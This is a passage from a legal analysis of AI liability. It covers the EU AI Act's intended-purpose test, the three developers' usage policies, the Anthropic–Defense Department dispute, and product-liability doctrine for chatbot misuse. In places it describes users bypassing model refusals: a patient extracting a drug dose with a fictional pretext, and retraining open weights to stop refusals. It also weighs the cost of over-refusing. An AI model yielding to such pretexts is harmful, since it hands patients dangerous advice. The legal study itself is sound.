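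The European Commission still presents the May text of the guidelines as a draft on its website, so paragraph 12 could change. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that consultation closed on 23 July 2026 after an extension and that the Commission has promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Should the provider's word settle it?

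The argument for relying on the provider is that the company that makes a product chooses what it is for, and its instructions and advertising show what it chose, so those statements should determine its duties.

The first step is convincing for a device like BioSemi's, and it would be useful if it held for AI too. Article 3(18) defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so without a stated purpose nobody can say how accurate the system has to be, or at what. The step is less convincing for a general-purpose system, whose provider has in effect left customers to choose the purpose. Savova accepts this and concludes that customers should take on the duties as well. But as Reed and colleagues pointed out, customers often lack the technical knowledge to carry them out.

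A regulator can check what a provider says about its system before anyone gets hurt. But a company has a reason to write cautious terms for the regulator and enthusiastic advertising for the customer. A company may also want its product to appear regulated. In *Diagramm Halbach*, the national court had observed that some wristband manufacturers may have added the mark of conformity with medical-device law purely for marketing. The draft guidelines respond by comparing all of a provider's materials, so a bold advertisement can override even a careful disclaimer.

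Even if both steps are right, the conclusion needs a further premise, that duties should depend on a system's purpose and not on its danger. EU legislators have not applied that premise consistently. Under the 2026 amendment, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aims does not count as a safety component, which is a test of purpose. But the exemption excludes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever purpose the provider intended. The new ban on AI-made sexual images likewise covers some systems whose makers never intended them to produce such images.

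Critics of the purpose test object that providers can avoid their duties through how they describe a system's purpose. The draft guidelines make this harder but still allow it. Paragraph 12 covers how a provider describes the limits on use, but doesn't require the provider to block the excluded use or check whether customers respect the exclusion. A company that removes hiring from every brochure could keep its chatbot out of the high-risk category while recruiters go on using it for hiring.

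A provider that excludes a use gives up that part of the market. Savova reported that the most advanced business customers already examine usage policies when they negotiate licences. Providers face less of this pressure in the consumer market, where few people read the terms and a provider that doesn't enforce an exclusion loses few sales.

Providers have the opposite complaint, that the draft would hold them responsible for uses they never wanted. A small firm with a general writing assistant may never have thought about recruitment, yet if it doesn't rule out that use, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. The complaint is fair, but the firm can easily solve the problem by stating a clear limit and keeping to it in its advertising. However, if every cautious provider excludes every use in Annex III, customers lose lawful and possibly valuable uses, and a business that goes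 ahead anyway may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

On balance, the draft's approach is better than taking the terms of service at face value, because a provider's promises to customers count against the provider. But it does not cover a provider that prohibits a use in all its materials while knowing that customers ignore the prohibition. The FDA's willingness to consider design and the circumstances of distribution would help in that case, although under the off-label rule even the FDA does not treat knowledge of a use as intent.

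### The dose question

In variant B, the clinic's booking bot gives a wrong dose to a patient who asked in good faith. Annex III does not list dose advice, so if the bot is high-risk, it is most likely as a medical device. Its function is close to that of the software in *Snitem*, because it can look up the patient's records and would be using them to guard against an excessive dose if it drew on them to say how much is safe.

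The medical intention is missing. The clinic wanted a booking service, and the developer's terms may exclude diagnosis and treatment, as OpenAI's do. The blank wristbands were the reverse case, since they came with claims about patient safety but had no medical function. The Advocate General's exception in *Brain Products* would not help the patient either, because nothing about a booking bot is solely medical. On the case law so far, the bot is probably not a medical device and so not high-risk by this route. The provider would then have no duty under Article 9 to plan for dose questions, however predictable they are.

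The developer's marketing could change this. If its advertisements show the chatbot advising people about their medication, then on the draft's reasoning a clause in the terms that rules out medical use would not be enough to keep that use out of the intended purpose. A promise of "help with your care" on the clinic's website would count only if the clinic had become the provider, because the definition refers to the provider's materials.

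Even if the bot were classified as high-risk, the high-risk rules for medical devices do not start until 2 August 2028, so a patient harmed by the bot in 2027 could not rely on them. That patient would have to turn to negligence or product liability, where a court can consider what the maker should have expected as well as what it said the bot was for.

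## What usage policies can and cannot settle

In a lawsuit over a wrong dose, the developer will probably point to its usage policy and argue that somebody broke it. The policy is part of a contract, so it can settle many questions between the companies that signed it but far fewer about the injured patient.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers varied widely in what they banned and rarely disclosed how they enforced the bans. Two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since rewritten their rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is nearly two years old and by far the shortest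 of the three.

### What the three policies forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban child sexual abuse material, fraud, malware, harassment and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Their policies differ more on lawful activities. OpenAI bans real-money gambling and political campaigning. Anthropic and Google ban sexually explicit content in general, while OpenAI bans only certain kinds, such as content made without consent.

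Medical advice is another difference, and the clinic's booking bot shows how much depends on the wording.

| Variant | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Dose question in good faith | The clinic probably breaks the rule on tailored advice that requires a licence | The clinic breaks the rules unless a qualified person reviews the dose first | No rule clearly covers it |
| C. Dose obtained with a short story | The patient gets round a safeguard | The patient jailbreaks the model | The patient manipulates the model |
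| E. Other patients' slots cancelled | The clinic may have automated a high-stakes medical action without human review | The clinic answers for its agent, which may have set waiting-list priority without review | Possibly an unsupervised automated decision in healthcare |

The patient who asks in good faith breaks none of these rules. OpenAI's rule covers whoever builds or offers a tool that gives others licensed advice, here the clinic. Anthropic requires that a qualified person review a recommended dose before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and that the patient be told AI produced it. General information is exempt, so a bot needs a reviewer to tell this patient how much of a drug to take but not to explain how the drug works.

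Anthropic also states that running into a block is not in itself a violation. A patient who accepts the refusal has done nothing wrong. The breach occurs when the patient invents a short story to get around it. Google may make exceptions for artistic purposes, but a patient who only pretends to be writing fiction has no such purpose.

### How the rules reach the user

Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs, including the end users of products that other companies build on its model. But a contract requires agreement, and US courts generally expect at least reasonable notice of the terms. A patient who opens a chat window on the clinic's website has probably never seen Anthropic's policy.

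The clinic did agree to it. In practice, the developer binds the clinic, and the clinic has to bind its patients through its own website terms. If the clinic has no such terms, the patient in variant C has broken a rule they never accepted.

OpenAI used to require customers to register their applications. According to its changelog, it dropped this requirement in November 2022 and turned to automated and manual monitoring instead. The current policy requires approval for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for businesses that only build a model into an application, so the clinic could launch its bot without OpenAI's approval.

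Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rely on licences to apply their rules to later users. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a family of downloadable medical models, forbids certain uses of the models and of anything derived from them. It also forbids allowing others to use them in those ways, so a clinic that adapted a model and passed it to a sister clinic would have to monitor how the sister clinic used it. Each time the model is passed on, its new users are further removed from anyone who dealt with Google.

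### How developers enforce them

Developers with hosted models can refuse a request, watch for patterns of abuse and cut off access. Anthropic's real-time safeguards block some outputs, and its staff may warn, slow down, suspend or ban a customer. Security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards. On a help page about its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google says it uses both automated systems and human review, and that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account. For businesses that connect to its Gemini models, Google scans for abuse automatically, then manually checks projects that keep looking suspicious, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page. OpenAI and Google both let users appeal.

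These enforcement measures work only when requests pass through the developer's servers. They also can't easily target one of the clinic's patients, because the patients reach the model through the clinic's account. If the developer closes that account over one patient's jailbreak, every other patient loses the booking service.

Once the weights are public, the developer loses these tools. The model runs on someone else's computers, so the developer sees no requests, cannot block an answer and has no account to close. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer can still sue for breach of the licence, but this helps only if it learns of the breach, identifies the person responsible and finds that they can pay. A hospital with a legal department will probably respect the licence, but an anonymous user who wants help with a crime has little reason to, so the licence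 mostly restrains the people least likely to cause trouble.

### Caps and indemnities

A breach of the policy matters most in deciding what the companies owe each other. If the patient who used the short story sues Anthropic and wins $300,000, the clinic could owe Anthropic the full sum plus legal costs, because the clinic's indemnity has no cap. If the model's errors instead cost the clinic $300,000 in lost business, and the clinic pays $200 a month, it could probably recover no more than $2,400 from Anthropic.

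The indemnity is worth only what the clinic or its insurer can pay. If the clinic goes bankrupt, Anthropic still owes the patient the whole award. A large hospital chain can negotiate better terms, while a small practice usually has to accept the standard ones. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions bans certain indemnities.

### People the contract does not bind

The patients whose records leaked or whose appointments the bot cancelled never agreed to anything with the developer, so a usage policy cannot take away their claims. A court may still read the policy as evidence of how careful the companies were. The policies also do not bind the stranger who planted the text, although his conduct would break all three.

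Even a user who clicked "I agree" may not be bound by the terms. In most US states, people under 18 can cancel most contracts they have made, so an age limit or a liability waiver in the terms may not hold against a teenager. The developer can still argue that the teenager's conduct contributed to the harm, because that argument does not require a valid contract. OpenAI relied on its terms to make this argument when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company.

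Adults have some protection too. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, contrary to good faith. The first example on the directive's list of terms that may be unfair is one that limits a business's liability for a customer's death or injury. US courts can refuse to enforce terms they find unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had given up the right to sue for negligence. Courts are much more willing to enforce a cap between two businesses, so the clinic's 2,400-dollar limit would probably stand.

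Regulators can look past the terms too, as the European Commission does in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

### Does a prohibition show that the developer saw it coming?

A developer that bans a use has shown that it anticipated that use, so an injured person can cite the ban against the defence that nobody could have expected the harm. If the policy forbids jailbreaking, the developer knew that users would try it, and the injured person's lawyer will ask what else the developer did to prevent it. A rule that few people read is a weak precaution when the developer could have added a filter cheaply.

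Developers can reasonably reply that their lists of banned uses are broad and resemble one another, so a ban on "illicit activities" hardly proves that a company foresaw one particular accident. The ban is also itself a precaution. And if courts treated every listed danger as an admission, lawyers would advise developers to write shorter lists, which would leave users with less warning.

Developers may list fewer uses in their policies if courts hold the lists against them. Courts can address this by treating a list only as evidence that the developer foresaw a use, not that it was at fault. The objection that lists are too broad to show foresight has force for vague entries but very little for specific ones. Anthropic's policy, for example, names recommending a dose as a high-risk use. A developer with that entry in its policy could hardly call a question about doses unforeseeable, although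 it could still argue that requiring a human reviewer was a sensible response.

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars using a safety measure that a company took after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. A plaintiff can cite a prohibition that was in the usage policy before the injury, but usually not one that the developer added afterward.

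A developer's monitoring records can be stronger evidence against it than its usage policy. A policy that prohibits dosing advice shows that the developer expected some users to seek it, whereas a log may show that the developer knew a particular clinic's chatbot was giving it. A developer that monitors closely can prevent more harm but will also find it harder to claim it didn't know. If courts penalized developers for problems they found but not for those they chose not to look for, developers would have less reason to monitor.

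### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Small customers accept a developer's usage policy as written, but in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, refused to do so.

The two sides had worked together without much trouble. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defence version of the usage policy, looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that kill without a person making the decision). Anthropic could not technically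 enforce these limits or directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

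Anthropic gave two reasons for setting limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a manufacturer is well placed to judge its product's reliability. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a view about what the law should forbid, on which a manufacturer has less authority. The company accepted that the department makes military decisions. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, it offered contract wording that disclaimed any right to veto lawful operational decisions.

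The department's supporters respond that a limit on lawful operations is a veto, even if the contract does not call it one. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights.

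The department also feared depending on the company. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, and to an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

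Even people sympathetic to Anthropic saw a problem with how it worded its limits. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, asked what the company meant by "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" and advised it to refine both terms. A buyer needs to know where a limit lies to plan around it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different procurement laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a fair process, and had not shown that the company met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The judge noted that the department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

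On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law, a 2018 statute with a broader definition of supply chain risk. The majority held that the definition includes the risk that a company will "manipulate" a product so that it stops performing a function, and that the company's motives don't matter. Anthropic had said it had no remote off-switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not keep using an old one forever. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the statute to deliberate subversion, which would not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

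The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because neither court held that the department had to accept Anthropic's limits or that Anthropic had to drop them. Either side could refuse the deal, as in any sale, and the dispute is over how severely the government may punish a seller for refusing. The financial stakes are high for Anthropic, which presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

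A seller that accepts "all lawful uses" can no longer argue that a lawful but disastrous use broke its policy, and the buyer has a weaker case for blaming the seller. But if the seller warned in writing that the model wasn't ready for a task and then sold it for that task, an injured third party could cite the warning as evidence that the seller knew of the risk. Large private customers could press for similar "all lawful uses" terms. OpenAI still sets its own limits. Its November policy requires national-security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force and forbids mass domestic surveillance.

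Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. In the meantime, the September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

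## Foreseeable misuse in product liability

An injured patient can bring a product liability claim without having agreed to the developer's terms. The patient must show that the product was defective, and the maker will often reply that the patient used it wrongly. Some US courts once accepted this defense whenever the maker had not intended the use, but most now accept it only if the maker could not reasonably have expected the misuse. The EU's new product liability directive takes nearly the same position.

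### From intended use to foreseeable use

Lawsuits over car crashes brought about much of the change. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a driver died when another car hit his from the side, and his widow argued that the frame should have had side rails. A federal appeals court rejected the claim on the grounds that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the maker can foresee them. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another federal appeals court disagreed. A head-on crash had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. The court reasoned that makers know many of their cars will crash, so they must take reasonable care to protect the people inside. Most courts followed *Larsen*, and the court that had decided *Evans* overruled it in 1977.

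Maryland's highest court went further in *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975). Two teenagers wanted to scent a candle, and one of them poured Fabergé cologne over it, below the flame. The cologne, which was mostly alcohol, caught fire and burned the other teenager, Nancy Moran, who was standing nearby. The court restored the jury's verdict for Moran. It held that Fabergé could be liable without foreseeing this exact accident, because people keep cologne at home, where there are often flames, and a warning on the bottle would have cost very little.

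The outcome depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the misuse. Hardly anyone would predict that a teenager would pour cologne on a candle, but anyone could predict that cologne would come near a flame. Variant C, in which the patient gets a dose by claiming to write a short story, can also be described narrowly or broadly. A developer would call it an elaborate deception, while the patient's lawyer would say that a sick person asked again after a refusal.

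In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), the misuse was also dangerous and illegal. A driver who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles an hour on tyres that were not safe beyond about 85, and the tread came off one of them. The driver died and his passenger was injured. A federal appeals court, applying Louisiana law, held the car's maker, Ford, liable for failing to warn adequately about the tyres. The car appealed to young drivers partly because it was fast, so Ford should have expected some of them to drive it fast.

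A claim can still fail because of the misuse. In *Daniell v. Ford* (1984), a woman shut herself in the boot of a Ford, intending to kill herself, and was trapped there for nine days. She argued that the boot should have had an inside release. A federal court in New Mexico dismissed her claim because Ford could not have foreseen this use and she knew the danger of closing the lid.

*Daniell* would not necessarily protect a chatbot developer whose user dies by suicide. Nothing about the car boot encouraged the woman to harm herself, whereas families suing chatbot companies allege that the chatbot encouraged the user to do so. What counts as foreseeable also changes as accidents become known. After several children died in car boots in 1998, US regulators made an inside release compulsory in new cars.

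### Two tests for a defective design

An injured person who shows that a use was foreseeable must still prove that the design was defective. US courts take their tests for defective design largely from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law.

Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) makes a seller liable for a product in a defective condition that is "unreasonably dangerous", however careful the seller was. Under the official comments, the danger must exceed what an ordinary consumer would expect, which lawyers call the consumer expectations test. The comments also exclude injuries from abnormal handling, such as knocking a bottle against a radiator to open it. The test works well when a product fails in a way that anyone would recognise as wrong, but less well when consumers have no settled idea of how safe the product could be. In *Soule v. General Motors*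 (1994), the California Supreme Court confined the test to cases that can be decided from everyday experience.

A patient could say that nobody expects a clinic's AI assistant to recommend a dangerous dose. The developer would answer that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. If the developer won that argument, developers would face less liability under the test because their products are known to be unreliable.

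Under the risk-utility test in the Third Restatement (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product "not reasonably safe". Courts weigh the extra safety against cost, lost usefulness and any new dangers, and treat consumer expectations as one factor. The injured person usually has to identify the better design, which tends to require an expert. This may be easier with chatbots, since a competing chatbot may already refuse the request that caused the harm. Proving that the alternative would have worked as well otherwise is harder.

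California lets the injured person use either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), Ray Barker, who had little experience with high-lift loaders, was filling in for the regular operator of one. The loader began to tip on uneven ground, and falling lumber hit him after he jumped off. The trial judge told the jury to consider only whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and the jury found for the defendants. The California Supreme Court reversed because the jury should also have considered reasonably foreseeable uses. Inexperienced substitutes commonly operate machines on rough ground at building sites, which makes such use foreseeable.

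The court in *Barker* also shifted part of the burden of proof. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps people who cannot see how a product works, including almost anyone who uses a chatbot.

### Warnings

A developer may defend itself by pointing to the line under the chat window that tells users to check important answers with a professional. The comments to the Second Restatement supported this defence, since they allowed a seller to assume that people would read and follow a warning. The Third Restatement rejects that assumption. It requires a maker to design a danger out of the product if it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

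The Texas Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label on the tyre warning against it, and the tyre exploded. He still won, because the maker could have used a safer design for the edge of the tyre. A safer design also protects people who overlook a warning or forget it under pressure.

Warnings still matter when no reasonable design would remove the danger, as with a kitchen knife. When the danger is hidden, as with the cologne, a missing warning can be the sole basis for a claim. A disclaimer on the clinic's bot would help the developer only if filtering out dose questions would have been unreasonable.

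### When misuse ends a claim and when it reduces the award

If the maker could not reasonably have expected the misuse, the design was not defective and the claim fails. The claim also fails if the injury would have happened with any sensible design. Under a Michigan statute, a maker is liable for harm caused by misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

If the misuse was foreseeable and a better design would have prevented the harm, most US states reduce the award by the injured person's share of the fault. A patient who loses $100,000 and bears 30% of the fault would receive $70,000. In many states, someone who bears more than half the fault receives nothing, so even foreseeable misuse can defeat a claim if it was reckless enough.

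Courts treat changes to a product separately from misuse. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a young worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for the design, despite evidence that the manufacturer knew what its customer was doing. The same court limited the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard his employer had removed. It held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn people about using the grinder without the guard.

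Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to stop refusing has altered the product, much as the employer did by cutting the gate. A patient who talks a hosted chatbot out of refusing leaves the software unchanged, so a court should treat variant C as a use of the product and ask whether the developer could have expected it.

### The price of a filter

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the risk-utility test. Suppose a developer sells a booking bot to many clinics, and patients hold a million conversations with it each year. In 20,000 of them, a patient asks in good faith about a dose, as in variant B. The bot gives a dangerously wrong answer to 1% of these questions, or 200 a year. One in 20 of the patients who get a wrong answer takes the dose and suffers an injury valued at $50,000, so there are ten injuries a year.

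The injured patient's lawyer proposes a filter that recognises 90% of dose questions and tells the patient to phone the clinic. The filter prevents nine of the ten injuries, but it turns away 18,000 patients, 17,820 of whom would have received a harmless answer. It also mistakes 1% of the other 980,000 conversations for dose questions. Each unnecessary call costs the patient and the clinic $5 in time.

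| Item | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries avoided | 9 × $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Running the filter | 1,000,000 × $0.02 | −$20,000 |
| Dose questions sent to the phone | 18,000 × $5 | −$90,000 |
| Other requests blocked by mistake | 9,800 × $5 | −$49,000 |
| Net benefit | | $291,000 |

On these figures the filter is worth having, and a bot without it is probably defective. The developer's best reply is that the refusals may do more harm than the filter prevents. That would be true if each refusal cost more than about $15. Refusals could also injure patients. If one in 1,500 of the patients denied a harmless answer guessed the dose instead of phoning and was injured, the filter would cause about 12 injuries a year while preventing nine.

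The patient's lawyer could propose a better alternative that connects the patient directly to a nurse. If this raised the cost of each dose question to $8 and stopped the guessing, the net benefit would still be $237,000. A developer therefore cannot defend a design just by showing that one crude safeguard would have made things worse. Juries rarely do these calculations, but both sides argue about the same quantities, and a developer that never measured its wrongful refusals will struggle to prove that they were too costly.

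### The European directive

Under the European Union's product liability directive, courts judge a product by the safety that the public at large, not the particular victim, may rightly expect. They must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for. The injured person does not have to propose a better design, and the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect. German courts nevertheless compared safer alternatives and their costs under the old directive, and may well continue to do so.

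According to the recitals, foreseeable use covers the use described in the maker's information, the ordinary use that follows from the design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". It also includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration at a machine or the predictable behaviour of children. Under the directive, foreseeable misuse counts even if the maker's stated purpose is harmless, unlike under the AI Act's rules on which systems are high-risk.

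A patient who asks the clinic's bot about a dose in good faith fits easily within this. The patient with the short story is less certain to succeed. Lying to a booking bot is lawful and predictable, but a court could find it unreasonable, particularly if the bot's refusal explained the danger and told the patient whom to call. Even if the court accepted the use as foreseeable, it could reduce the compensation because the patient was partly at fault. The word "lawful" may also exclude cases that an American court would allow, such as that of the speeding driver in *LeBouef*.

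Warnings carry less weight than under the old US rule. They cannot by themselves make a defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

Several rules cover software that changes after release. A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates within its control, and it has control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that hosts its own chatbot therefore stays responsible for a fault introduced by an update. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a recital states that a maker whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

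A maker must meet cybersecurity requirements when it releases a product. It can also be liable for failing to supply security updates that the product needs later, though not if the owner was offered an update and didn't install it.

However, the developer is not liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. The company's own ignorance is irrelevant. This defence will hardly excuse wrong medical answers, which everyone in the industry knows about, but a developer might use it for a failure that no researcher had yet seen.

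The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Under the recitals, which give machine learning as an example of such complexity, the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. An American claimant who must present a reasonable alternative design has a much harder task.

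### National laws are late

The old product liability rules cover products that reach the market before 9 December 2026, and Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered those that reach it after 9 December, so neither covered a product launched on that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) extended the new directive to products that reach the market after 8 December.

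Chatbots already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, until someone substantially modifies them. An update can be a substantial modification if it both changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment and increases or changes the hazard. Developers replace their models so often that many chatbots will probably come under the new rules soon, although some developers will argue that they had foreseen the updates.

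Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft closed on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

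The delay matters because a directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a state has turned it into national law. A patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to sue under the old national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state for its delay.

The finished laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a lower threshold for presuming a defect when proof is difficult. This may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own.

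### Is a chatbot a product?

Under the directive, software is a product in the EU, but US law is less clear. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, extends the term to similar things such as electricity, and excludes services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, so it is uncertain whether strict liability will apply to language models.

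In older cases, courts treated some printed information as a product but not all of it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The same court had earlier treated aeronautical charts as products, and in *Winter* it explained that a chart is like a compass, a technical tool that people use to do a job. A chatbot that discusses medicine in general resembles the encyclopedia, while one that looks up a patient's records and returns a dose is closer to the chart.

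The main ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. After her 14-year-old son died by suicide, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that strict liability did not apply to the app because software is not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal district court in Florida rejected that argument and let most of the claims go ahead.

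The judge treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. She reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and The Dispatch explains that a court at that stage assumes everything the plaintiff alleges is true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death.

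The ruling never reached an appeals court. In July 2025 the judge refused the defendants permission for an early appeal, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places *Garcia* alongside the litigation over social media addiction, in which courts also looked at how a platform works and how it was designed. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought such lawsuits might destroy the AI industry.

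Larger cases have followed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In April, the judge in a separate federal suit over a murder-suicide rejected a parallel state lawsuit as grounds for dismissal, which left the product question open (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In May, Google asked another court to dismiss a father's claim over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

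Google's argument has some force. A manufacturer can inspect a ladder before selling it but can't inspect an answer that the model has not yet written. Treating each answer as a product could also make developers liable for ideas, which US law generally protects. The argument for treating the chatbot as a product is that the developer sells the same system to millions of people, controls how it is trained, which requests it refuses and how it checks a user's age, and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers.

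*Garcia* allows for both points by separating the design from the message, but the distinction is hard to apply because a lawyer can redescribe almost any harmful answer as a missing safeguard. If courts always accepted that argument, the limit would have no effect, but if they never did, a developer could leave out every safeguard and call the results expression. A workable approach is to ask whether the jury can judge the fault without judging an opinion. Whether the clinic's bot should have passed dose questions to a nurse is a question about design, even though the injury came through words. But a jury could not decide whether a chatbot was wrong to defend a bleak philosophy without judging an opinion.

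In the US, whether a chatbot counts as a product matters less than the litigation suggests. If it does not, the injured person can still sue for negligence, and the Third Restatement's design test already resembles negligence because it depends on what the maker could reasonably have done. Product status matters more in states that follow *Barker*, where the maker has to justify its design, and for claims against companies that only resold the product.

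The EU faces a similar problem because its directive does not treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will cite *Krone* when its chatbot gives a wrong dose. The patient can answer that the newspaper only printed a person's advice, whereas the chatbot's software produced the dose, and the new directive's recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution".

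## When the person harmed broke the rules of use

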